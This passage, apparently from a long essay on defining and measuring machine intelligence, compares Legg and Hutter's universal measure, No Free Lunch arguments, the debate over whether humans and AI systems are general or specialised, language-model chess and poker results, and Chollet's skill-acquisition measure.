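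We can estimate how many environments have a complexity of up to roughly n by considering programs about n bits long. A program can begin with an encoding of the number n, which takes K(n) bits and determines how much more the machine reads. The remaining n − K(n) bits can be anything. For example, they might specify which of two levers gives a reward in each of a series of numbered rooms. Each choice of these bits gives a different environment, so there are at least about 2^(n−K(n)) of them. A standard counting result shows that, apart from a constant factor, there are no more than that.

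Each of these environments weighs about 2^(−n), so together they weigh about

2^(n−K(n)) × 2^(−n) = 2^(−K(n))

This total falls slowly as n grows, because writing down n takes few bits. We need about log₂ n bits for its binary digits and at most about 2 log₂ log₂ n more to say how many digits there are. The environments near n bits therefore have a total weight of at least about 1/(n (log₂ n)²), up to a constant factor. At 100 bits, this lower bound is about 1/4,400 for the whole group, while each environment in it weighs less than 10^(−30).

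If we ignore the constants and treat this formula as exact, environments of more than 100 bits would have roughly 10% of the total weight, and those of more than a million bits would still have roughly 3.5%. The real shares depend on the reference machine. Hibbard notes that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of an agent's score, but some of them may be very complex. So Alexander is right that no single complex environment matters much, but "almost completely" is probably too strong for complex environments as a group.

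The AIQ test supports the same conclusion. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of its environments, but Legg and Veness report that programs of 20 symbols or more still made up a significant share. They had discarded many of the shortest programs for doing nothing useful, which raised the average length. They found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, but by 30 symbols many environments looked incomprehensible.

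None of this raises Deep Blue's score, because chess and its close variants are only a few of an enormous number of complex environments. But it does change the explanation for the low score. Complex environments can affect an agent's score when the agent can handle a large proportion of them, and Deep Blue can handle hardly any.

It also suggests a better objection to ranking π-basic so high. Most of the program for a typical complex environment is arbitrary detail, like the settings of the levers. If the agent keeps returning to the same rooms, it can succeed by trying the levers and remembering what happened, which is what π-basic does. If it visits each room only once and the settings follow no pattern, no agent can do better than guess. Chess, by contrast, has short rules that create a huge number of possibilities, and a good player has to work through some of them. A critic could therefore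 say that most of the measure's complex environments test memory and few test the kind of thinking that chess requires.

#### Voting instead of weighting

Alexander's *Intelligence via ultrafilters* replaces the weights with votes. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it, and a large lead counts no more than a small one. A simple majority isn't well defined for infinitely many voters, so Alexander uses an ultrafilter, a mathematical object that specifies which sets of voters are enough to win. He is mainly interested in free ultrafilters, for which no finite set is enough, so π-basic could get the votes of all the environments of up to 100 bits and still lose.

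This removes the bias towards simple environments, but it doesn't tell us how Deep Blue and π-basic rank. Logicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can give an explicit example of one. Different ultrafilters can rank the same two agents differently, so the ranking now depends on an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter instead of an arbitrary choice of reference machine. Alexander sees this as an advantage, because different electorates might measure different types of intelligence. One of his examples is an electorate made up only of chess games, in which the agent plays both White and Black against every program on an infinite list. Deep Blue would presumably rank above π-basic there.

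### Other ways to weight environments

Hibbard questions whether simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs when they are answers, such as possible explanations of what an agent has seen. In an intelligence test, however, the programs are the questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so he thinks they should arguably count for more. He recognises that weight can't keep increasing with program length, because if infinitely many environments have a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

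Hibbard proposes using a finite set of environments, with a lower and an upper limit on their size. The lower limit prevents a few trivial environments from dominating the score. The upper limit allows the tester to give larger environments more weight than smaller ones, and the tester can also give agents more time to learn them. Weighting all environments of a given size equally can make all agents score the same, so Hibbard prefers environments defined by programs in an ordinary programming language. He wants observations and actions to be numbers, because similar actions would then tend to have similar results, as they do in the physical world.

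Giving more weight to complex environments as a group adds very little to the weight of any one of them, including chess. Suppose we set the lower limit on complexity so high that the test included nothing simpler than chess. The complexity of chess would no longer count against Deep Blue, but the weight would be spread across an astronomical number of programs of about the same length as chess.

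#### Taking human knowledge for granted

A more promising way to give chess more weight is to leave out what people already know when measuring an environment's complexity. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest that a tester who wants the measure to reflect knowledge of the world could replace K(μ) with K(μ|D), the length of the shortest program for μ when the program can consult a body of background knowledge, D, without D counting toward its length. Their example of D is Wikipedia.

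They don't apply the idea to chess, but it would greatly shorten the program needed to describe chess. If D contained the rules in a form that a program could use, the program would only need to include their location in D. It takes about 20 bits to pick out one entry from a million, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The worked example's weight of 2^(−20) for chess would therefore be about right under this measure.

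The weight of chess is still only a millionth, and the simple environments would kevep their short programs and therefore their greater weight. The same background knowledge would also shorten the programs for Go, shogi, bridge and long division, none of which Deep Blue can do. So this change removes much of the penalty for the complexity of chess, but not the penalty for Deep Blue's narrowness. It also ties the measure to human culture, which Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid by basing it on computation.

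#### Counting only the environments that matter

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber propose restricting the environments to games and describing them in a language designed for the purpose. Chess should have a fairly short description in such a language. Their measure of complexity adds the logarithm of an environment's running time to the length of its description, so doubling the running time has about the same effect as lengthening the description by one bit. If a perfect chess opponent had to search Shannon's 10¹²⁰ possible games, its running time would add about 400 bits to the complexity, and it would have practically no weight. Weaker opponents would have much more weight, but chess would still be only one game among very many.

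Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber relate this kind of restriction to Ben Goertzel's idea of "pragmatic general intelligence". A tester could concentrate on a domain of interest, such as the tasks at which humans excel, instead of considering every computable environment. Deep Blue's rank would then depend on what the tester wanted. It would rank near the top for a club that needed a strong chess opponent and near the bottom for a household that needed help with cooking, shopping and repairs. Both rankings could be useful, but the first would only measure skill at chess, as a chess rating already does.

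## Can a finite system be generally intelligent, or must it specialise?

The weights on environments also matter to a more basic objection, that no agent can be general. David Wolpert and William Macready proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997) that no method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. Some critics conclude that a machine must specialise to be good at anything. If they are right, Deep Blue can't be faulted for being narrow.

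### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready's result is about search. Suppose an algorithm is looking for high values of an unknown function f on a finite set of points. At each step it picks a point it hasn't tried and sees the value there, so after m steps it has a list, d, of m values. For any two algorithms a and b, and any list d,

Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

where each sum runs over every possible function f. Both algorithms produce any given list equally often, so no way of scoring the lists can separate them. Averaged over all functions, an algorithm that moves towards high values finds them no sooner than one that moves away from them.

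A small prediction problem shows why. A predictor sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and guesses the third. One predictor, the repeater, always guesses that the third bit will match the second, and another, the switcher, always guesses that it won't.

| First two bits | Possible sequences | Repeater is right for | Switcher is right for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
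| 01 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

Every predictor gets four of the eight sequences right, because each pair of opening bits is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in the other, and any guess is right for exactly one of them.

Suppose that 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. The repeater scores 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 2/3 and the switcher scores 1/3, because patterns now tend to continue.

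Unequal weights don't always help. If 000 and 001 have weight 1/4 each and the other strings 1/12 each, every predictor again scores 1/2, because the two possible endings are still equally likely after each opening. An agent can only do better than chance if what it has seen makes one continuation more likely than another. Leike and Hutter's machine that scrambles every agent's actions removes this advantage in a similar way, so all agents score the same on it.

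Because the theorem weights all sequences equally, its average also mostly measures how well an agent predicts noise. There are fewer than 2⁹⁰ programs shorter than 90 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of all 100-bit sequences can be produced by a program that short, and nearly all the rest look like coin tosses.

#### Legg and Hutter's reply

Bruce Edmonds used the theorem to argue that a universal definition of intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that it doesn't apply to their measure, because their weights favour simple environments and so are far from uniform. They accepted that some broader theorem might limit the scores of agents that a computer can run. They knew of no such theorem, but thought that one would suggest their definition was too broad.

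A limit of this kind is easy to prove for prediction. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program for this sequence is just the predictor's program with a few extra instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must have roughly that level of complexity itself.

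This rules out a short program that can learn everything, but it may not lower a longer one's score much. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sequence designed to defeat it has a weight of roughly 2^(−1000), far too small to affect the total noticeably. The more serious gap in Legg and Hutter's reply is that Υ sets no limit on how long an agent can compute before each action, while a real machine has limited computing power for all its tasks. Edmonds's objection fails, but we still don't know how general a machine with limited computing power can be.

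### The case that humans are specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that no system with limited resources, including a human, is generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, is a co-author.

Goldfeder and colleagues think people call human intelligence general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and recognising objects. Humanity as a whole can also train someone for almost any job, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both reasons circular, because humans are bound to meet a standard of generality based on what humans do. Evolution prepared us for what our ancestors needed. Walking feels easy to us and chess feels hard, but chess is easier than walking for computers,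 a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. We feel general, they say, because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

Their most striking example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many people regard as the best chess player in history. He shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet computers play much better, and writing a program that does so is no longer particularly difficult. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and the ratings support this. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that the Computer Chess Rating Lists had the engine Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444 on 19 April 2026. Carlsen's highest official rating is 2882, though engines and people play in separate pools, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

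But this shows only that human skill at chess has a ceiling, not that humans can learn only a narrow range of tasks. Deep Blue isn't much good at chess either by the standard of the best machines. Carlsen learned the game with a brain that didn't evolve for it, and he could presumably have learned shogi instead. To show that our range is narrow, Goldfeder and colleagues need examples of useful tasks that people can't learn at all. Echolocation, which they mention, is a better example, although some blind people have taught themselves a basic form of it by clicking their tongues.

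#### The argument from finite resources

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that any person or machine with a finite amount of energy can either concentrate it on a finite set of tasks or spread it over infinitely many. If a system spreads its energy, the share for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates its energy should do better on the tasks it chose. For this reason, they list Legg and Hutter's definition among those that fail because they are not feasible.

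This argument assumes that the system must divide its energy roughly evenly. A system scored by Υ has no reason to do this, because on any reference machine a finite number of environments carries nearly all the weight. The argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with another. π-basic, the table-keeping learner, is a small counterexample because it uses the same simple mechanism in every environment.

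The top of a scale also doesn't have to be reachable in the way a goal does. No finite agent can reach the top of Legg and Hutter's scale, but agents can still get different scores below it, as the simple learners in Legg and Veness's experiment did.

Goldfeder and colleagues make a stronger argument about planning. Finding a plan can be intractable in the worst case, even for problems with simple formal rules. An agent that restricts the situations it has to handle can exploit their structure and avoid the worst cases. This argument depends on computing time, which Υ leaves out. Deep Blue could find good moves within the time limit because Hsu's team had built so much about chess into it.

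They also borrow from ecology the argument that a generalist organism has traits that suit several environments, but never the best combination for any one of them. This is convincing for bodies, because a limb can't be both the best fin and the best wing, but less so for software, which can load different instructions for each job.

#### Adaptability without "general"

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace artificial general intelligence as the field's goal with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would have it if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. Deep Blue acquired none, so it would do as badly on this measure as on Υ.

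Goldfeder and colleagues criticise Legg and Hutter partly for emphasising ability over adaptability. Their own view is close to that of psychologists such as Binet and Dearborn, who defined intelligence as adapting and learning. Goldfeder and colleagues object mainly to the word "general", but they still want to know how wide a range of tasks a system can learn, as well as how quickly it learns them. Their proposal therefore keeps some of what other people mean by generality.

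Measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing which tasks to test, since a system may learn board games quickly and languages slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues count only tasks that have utility but leave it to others to define utility, so the chess club and the household that wanted help with the cooking would still disagree about which tasks count.

### General or universal?

LeCun had been arguing that human intelligence is not general before the paper came out. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence".

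Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish universal from general intelligence. A universally intelligent agent would act well in every computable environment, which is Legg and Hutter's standard, while a generally intelligent one only has to be able to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. Hassabis, who called brains "extremely general", thinks the brain meets the second standard in the sense that a Turing machine does.

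Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans are not generally intelligent. They doubt that the brain is even approximately equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

People can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of 60 yes-or-no facts has to cover 2⁶⁰ combinations, so writing down an arbitrary one takes 2⁶⁰ bits, or about 144 million gigabytes. Almost none of these rules can be described much more briefly, so almost all of them are too long for anyone to remember. But the fraction is tiny because it counts every rule equally, as the No Free Lunch theorem does. A rule with no shorter description has no pattern to discover, so the only way to learn it is to memorise the answers one at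 a time. Machines can't do any better, so it seems odd to call this a human blind spot.

Hassabis's standard has the opposite fault of being too easy to meet. Even the supercomputer inside Deep Blue could run any program that fit in its memory. Learning a task means finding a suitable program through experience. Given unlimited time, memory and data, even a system that blindly tries one program after another may eventually find one. Kasparov and Deep Blue differ in what they can learn in an afternoon or a year, and Hassabis's definition, as Goldfeder and colleagues report it, doesn't account for that difference.

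Legg and Hutter are closer to LeCun on this point than one might expect, since they doubted that humans would score very high on their measure, Υ. They thought people would do well in extremely simple environments but were unsure how they would do in more complex ones. They had no experimental evidence, and the later study by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gives their doubt only weak support. Υ doesn't use humans as its standard, so Legg and Hutter can call humans specialised and still treat range as the measure of intelligence.

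Both sides can therefore accept that no finite system does everything well. They still need to know how much being broad reduces a system's performance on tasks that have some structure to learn. This is partly an empirical question, and chess is a convenient place to start because general systems now play it too.

### Language models at chess

Language models are the broadest systems anyone has built, and for a long time they played chess badly. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a data-science platform owned by Google, launched Game Arena, a site where language models compete at games. It opened with a knockout chess tournament. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, eight general-purpose models played matches of up to four games between 4 and 7 August. Chessdom reported that the models received the game as text and had no tools.

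OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final* reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o4-mini 3.5–0.5 in the match for third place. No chess engines took part, and Google acknowledged in its launch post, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt".

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) ranked more than 50 models by their results against an opponent that moved at random, and rated only some of the best ones against an engine. Chess engines could not be ranked against a random opponent, because they would all win every game. In *Can LLMs Play Chess?*, Saplin noted in September 2025 that the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average player on Chess.com.

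#### The same models at poker

A larger Game Arena comparison, reported in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), used models available in February 2026. Eleven of them played 40 games of chess against each of the others, 20 with each colour. The models received the position and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that proposed an illegal move had three more tries before it lost the game. Ten of the models also played heads-up (two-player) poker, with 20,000 hands for each pair. To reduce the effect of luck, each pair played every deal twice, swapping cards the second time.

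The chess ratings below are relative to the weakest model, which is rated 0, so they can't be compared with human ratings. The poker results are in multiples of the big blind, a standard forced bet.

| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands of poker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
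| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 |

The best chess player in the group lost money at poker, while Claude Opus 4.5, one of the worst at chess, made a profit. So even these broad systems have strengths and weaknesses in one game that don't carry over to another. This partly supports LeCun's side, though a person who is better at chess than at poker is hardly a specialist the way Deep Blue was.

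The two Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries a game on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think this is partly because the models had memorised standard openings. That would agree with what Pleiss and colleagues found when they gave language models unfamiliar positions. Starting the games from 20 different popular openings made little difference to the ranking.

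#### General models against a chess-trained one

The most recent comparison, from October 2026, includes a specialist. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes a chess model called Queen, which connects a small language model to a neural network from Leela Chess Zero. The Leela network processes the board position, and the language model learns to use its output. The researchers first trained Queen to answer questions about positions, such as which pieces could give check. Seven more rounds of training followed. In each round, Queen analysed the positions that its candidate moves would lead to, and another program combined the analyses into one explanation. Queen was then trained on the explanations that led to better play.

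Queen and three general models each played four games against each of eight chess programs of different strengths. The rating scale was set so that the ratings would roughly match those on the website Lichess.

| Player | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster on Lichess | 2730 |
| Queen | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

Queen leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 626 points, so it should score about 97% in games between them. Bhaskar and colleagues estimate that Queen is about a thousand times smaller than the general models, and they report that a single game with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15.

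Thirty-two games are too few for a precise rating, and all began from one of two openings. *CHSM8* (2026), by another team, reports a much lower rating for Queen, 2354 after 200 games, on a scale based on a weakened version of Stockfish. The two scales don't match, so we can't simply subtract one rating from the other, but the difference is a good reason not to take "grandmaster level" too literally. Bhaskar and colleagues also didn't test the newest flagship models of October 2026, which may have narrowed the gap.

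Even so, general models have improved a lot. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained had a Lichess rating of 1550, higher than nearly half the players there, so a model rated around 2200 should beat most people who play chess online.

Specialists such as Stockfish and Leela are still far ahead. Google DeepMind also trained a network only on chess, with just 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess without searching ahead.

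#### What the gap can tell us

These results confirm that the way to get the best chess player is to build a system specifically for chess. They are weaker evidence that breadth itself holds the general models back. Google said at the launch of Game Arena that language models are not built to specialise in any particular game, so they may be worse at chess mostly because they have had less training in it. To measure how much breadth limits a model, someone would have to give a general model as much chess training as a specialist gets, then test both its chess and all its earlier abilities.

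Queen comes closer to this than the other tests, and the results are mixed. When Bhaskar and colleagues removed the Leela network from an early version of the model and gave it the position as text, its first move was sound in only 9.7% of tactical puzzles, down from 73.9%. Most of that version's skill therefore depended on the specialist part. Making one system do two jobs also weakened its play. Queen plays worse than Leela alone, which Bhaskar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words.

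Queen, the specialist, found better moves than Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol but explained them less accurately. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the explanations on a scale of 1 to 5 for correct use of chess concepts, and gave Queen 2.76, Gemini 3.30 and itself 3.61. We should be suspicious of the score it gave itself, but Gemini's score doesn't have that problem. Which model is the better chess assistant depends on whether you want strong moves or accurate explanations. The tests covered only chess, so we can't tell from them what else Queen can do.

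### Proteins and laundry

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Its designers chose its structure and training for that one problem, and in 2021 it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that also had to fold laundry would probably predict protein shapes less accurately.

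AlphaFold shows how much a specialist can achieve, but the programs it outperformed were mostly specialists too. Goldfeder and colleagues don't compare it with a general model that had similar training on proteins, so their claim about the laundry is a prediction. The prediction is plausible, because predicting protein structures and folding laundry have so little in common that practice at one is unlikely to help with the other.

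They also allow an exception that makes the prediction hard to test. They say the combined system might match the specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each task to a different part of itself. Many large language models already work roughly like this, passing each piece of text through only some of their parameters. But if a system that was excellent at folding both proteins and laundry would count as a success for specialisation, it is hard to see what result could count against it. Legg and Hutter would call that system more general, however it worked inside.

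#### Training one system on many tasks

Training one system on several tasks has sometimes helped its performance and sometimes hurt it, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. Performance can improve when the tasks share some structure, but it can get worse when they compete for the same parameters, an effect researchers call negative transfer.

Training a model on more languages can improve or worsen its performance. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau and colleagues (2020) trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text of their own. Beyond that, performance fell as more languages shared the model's limited capacity. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100, though a larger model lost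 less.

Something similar happened with robots. *Open X-Embodiment* (Open X-Embodiment Collaboration, 2023) pooled data from many laboratories, each with its own robots and tasks. Where a laboratory had little data, a model trained on the pooled data succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratory's own method. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the shared model did no better than the same design trained only on that laboratory's data, but a much larger shared model did better.

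In both cases, the loss in performance from added breadth depended on the size of the model. This is partly what Goldfeder and colleagues would expect, since a small system has less capacity to divide among tasks. But it also means we can't infer a fixed penalty for generality. A system may be too small to cover 100 languages well but still gain from covering 15, and a larger successor may cover all 100 with little difficulty.

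#### General methods and general agents

It also matters whether "general" describes the finished system or the method that produced it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents*, make a similar distinction between agents and frameworks. A general framework gives good results in any domain once it has training data from that domain, but an agent trained with it on household tasks may be useless at booking flights.

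Goldfeder and colleagues favour using general methods to build specialised systems. They agree with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that methods which improve with more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but think the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins. Deep Blue was a specialised system built with a specialised method, which relied on people's knowledge of chess.

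## Is a collection of specialists general, or only a system that learns?

We can make a system that sends each task to a specialised part as broad as we like by adding more parts. Imagine Deep Blue joined to thousands of other specialists, including programs that play Go, predict protein shapes and book flights, with a dispatcher that passes each task to the right one. This bundle would be far broader than Deep Blue. But none of its parts would learn, so if someone invented a new game, the bundle would be no more able to play it than Deep Blue alone.

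A collection of specialists would have a low universal intelligence, Υ, if they all played games as complex as chess, but adding a few dozen programs for the simplest environments could increase Υ a lot. The question is then whether the collection would deserve the higher score.

### Block's look-up table

Ned Block's conversation machine, which looks up all its replies in a table, is an extreme version of a bundle of specialists. As Legg and Hutter describe it, the machine could pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell from typed messages whether a hidden partner is a person or a computer. Even if the judge makes only ten remarks, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, the table would need 10³⁰ entries to cover every conversation.

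Legg and Hutter agree that nobody could build such a table. They also accept that the argument threatens their measure and every other test that considers only behaviour, because the machine is logically possible and seems to have no intelligence. Some researchers responded by proposing tests that also examine a system's internal workings. David Dowe proposed that a candidate for the Turing test should also have a compressed representation of its subject, which a table of answers lacks. R. R. Gudwin wanted testers to examine a system's structure and algorithms. Legg and Hutter reject this approach because they care about how well an agent works.

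Elsewhere in the same paper, Legg and Hutter seem to take the opposite view. Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski had proposed that an agent is intelligent if it excels at all the established tests of human intelligence. Legg and Hutter's objection to IQ tests for machines also applies to this proposal. They argue that a computer with a separate algorithm for each kind of question might get a respectable IQ score and still be "next to useless" at anything else.

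The two positions are consistent. Legg and Hutter object to the IQ machine because it performs badly outside the tests, and the same objection applies to Block's table unless it performs well everywhere. If engineers kept adding algorithms until the IQ machine also succeeded in a wide range of environments, Legg and Hutter would have no reason to call it unintelligent.

But this consistency is in tension with Legg and Hutter's introduction of Deep Blue, where they wrote that an intelligent agent can adapt and learn, and called this flexibility a defining characteristic of intelligence. A fixed table never learns. If they would still call it intelligent, then adaptability is only a way of achieving breadth, and an agent that achieves breadth another way is just as intelligent.

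Their position also creates a practical problem. Every real test uses a limited number of environments, so someone could build a bundle of specialists for exactly those. Legg and Hutter saw part of this problem when they warned that testers who ran environments in a fixed order would have to reset the agent between them so that it couldn't learn the order. But resetting the agent would not stop an engineer who had seen the list of environments from building a specialist for each one.

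### Why the formula can't exclude stored answers

If each round offers only finitely many observations and rewards, a large enough table could come as close as we like to the highest possible score on Υ. For example, it could come within 0.02 of AIXI, the theoretical agent with the top score.

1. The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1. If we list the environments from heaviest to lightest, we eventually reach a point where everything further down the list weighs less than 0.01 in total. An agent's value in any environment is at most 1, so nothing it does in those lighter environments can change its score by as much as 0.01.
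2. That leaves a finite number of environments. The total reward in each is also at most 1, so AIXI must earn nearly all its expected reward there within some finite number of rounds. We choose a number of rounds, m, large enough that less than 0.01 is still to come in any of them.
3. We write down what AIXI would do after every possible series of observations and rewards up to round m. This makes a finite table.
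4. An agent that follows the table earns exactly what AIXI earns in those environments up to round m. It therefore scores less than 0.02 below AIXI, even if it does nothing useful afterwards.

The same steps work for any margin, but they show only that the table exists. Nobody knows how to fill it in, because AIXI is uncomputable.

The size of the table depends mainly on the number of rounds. If the environment can send only four messages, a red or green light with or without a reward, a table for ten rounds has about 1.4 million entries, which would fit on a phone. If the available reward halves each round, those ten rounds include more than 99.9% of the total. But with the same four messages, a table for 100 rounds has about 10⁶⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. So Descartes was right that no machine could hold a separate arrangement for every occasion, at least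 if each arrangement is an entry in a table like this. A high score from a machine that someone could build would be good evidence that it used a more general method than a table.

#### The table still has to respond to evidence

It would be wrong to picture the table as a list of environments with the best policy beside each. The agent is never told which environment it is in, and has to work with what it has seen. In the Two Coins Game, for example, the fair and biased versions look the same at the start. If the two versions are equally likely, the best table for the first two rounds is:

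| What the agent has seen | Its next guess |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 heads |
| No heads | 1 head |
| One head | 1 head |
| Two heads | 2 heads |

The agent's second guess depends on how the coins fell in the first round, so the agent appears to learn. A collection of specialists needs something similar. Its dispatcher can distinguish chess from Go from its observations, but when two environments look alike, it has to use the results to choose a specialist.

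Even so, the table responds only to evidence that its author anticipated. In an environment left off the list, or after round m, its actions may be no better than chance, while AIXI would go on learning. Yet Υ gives the table, which is broad but can't adapt, almost the same score as AIXI. That should trouble anyone who ranked Kasparov above Deep Blue because he could cope with rules that nobody had prepared him for, though not someone who wants a machine that works in the environments that carry most of the weight.

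### Chollet's alternative

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition of intelligence that counts preparation against a system. He argued that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its skill at a task unless we know where the skill came from, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task, as Hsu's team did with chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data.

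To show how a system can gain skill from data, Chollet describes a program that stores game situations and a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar one in its memory. With enough examples it could master any video game, but it would understand nothing beyond those examples. He thought the neural networks of 2019 were much like this. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that beat it reliably.

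Chollet thinks chess misled researchers because people need general abilities to learn it. In 1973 Allen Newell wrote that chess involved planning, reasoning and several kinds of learning. Chollet replies that this is true of humans, who aren't born knowing how to play, but that a machine can take shortcuts that need none of those abilities.

In Chollet's view, the intelligence behind a hand-written program belongs to the engineer, and the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. Like Searle, he credits the engineers rather than the machine, but he would call a machine intelligent if it could do for itself what the engineers did for Deep Blue.

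#### The terms of the formula

Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. He separates a learner from the "skill program" it produces for each task. The learner trains on the task, then the finished skill program faces new situations without further help. The learner gets credit for each task in proportion to

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full formula also multiplies this by the value the tester places on the task. It averages over the courses of training the learner might go through, counting as zero any that leave it short of the required skill, and then over all tasks in the scope.

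- The scope is the set of tasks on which we measure the learner. Chollet wants it to consist of tasks that matter to people, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one universal scale.
- Priors are what the learner knows about the task before training. Take the shortest program that performs the task well enough. The priors are the fraction of that program's information that the learner already contains.
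- Experience is the relevant new information that the learner receives in training, as a fraction of the same program. Repeating something it has already absorbed adds nothing, but if a slow learner needs to see it again, it counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the program still missing when we have both the untrained learner and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training also works afterwards.

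That last term conflicts with Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. They want to reward agents for expecting the simplest pattern, while Chollet gives no credit for a task that can be solved that way. In his example, a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 with the label "false" and 0.15 with the label "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. But the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that remembered both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require keeping information that the past alone gives no reason to keep.

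#### Two learners compared

Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a new game, and the shortest program that plays it well is 1,000 bits long. One started with most of that information and the other with very little.

| | Prepared learner | Unprepared learner |
|---|---|---|
| Information it started with | 800 bits | 100 bits |
| Information from training | 100 bits | 500 bits |
| Information still missing | 100 bits | 400 bits |
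| Priors + experience | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Score, if skill is 1** | **0.11** | **0.67** |

The unprepared learner scores six times as high, although the two play equally well, because it had to supply more of the solution itself. If it had learned more slowly and had to repeat many of its lessons, its experience might have risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and its score would have fallen to 0.4.

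Deep Blue scores practically zero on this measure even at chess. It starts with a complete chess program, so there is nothing left to generalise. Combining it with thousands of other specialists doesn't help, because each of them also scores practically zero, and so does their average. The giant lookup table that nearly matches AIXI on Υ also scores zero, because its author wrote in all the answers beforehand.

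π-basic, the table-keeping learner that Legg and Hutter rank above Deep Blue, hardly does better. When a red light means left and a green light means right, the simplest rule that fits the training is all it needs, so the task has no generalisation difficulty. Chollet's measure therefore puts π-basic and Deep Blue together near the bottom, which may suit readers who found Legg and Hutter's ranking absurd.

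#### Objections to Chollet

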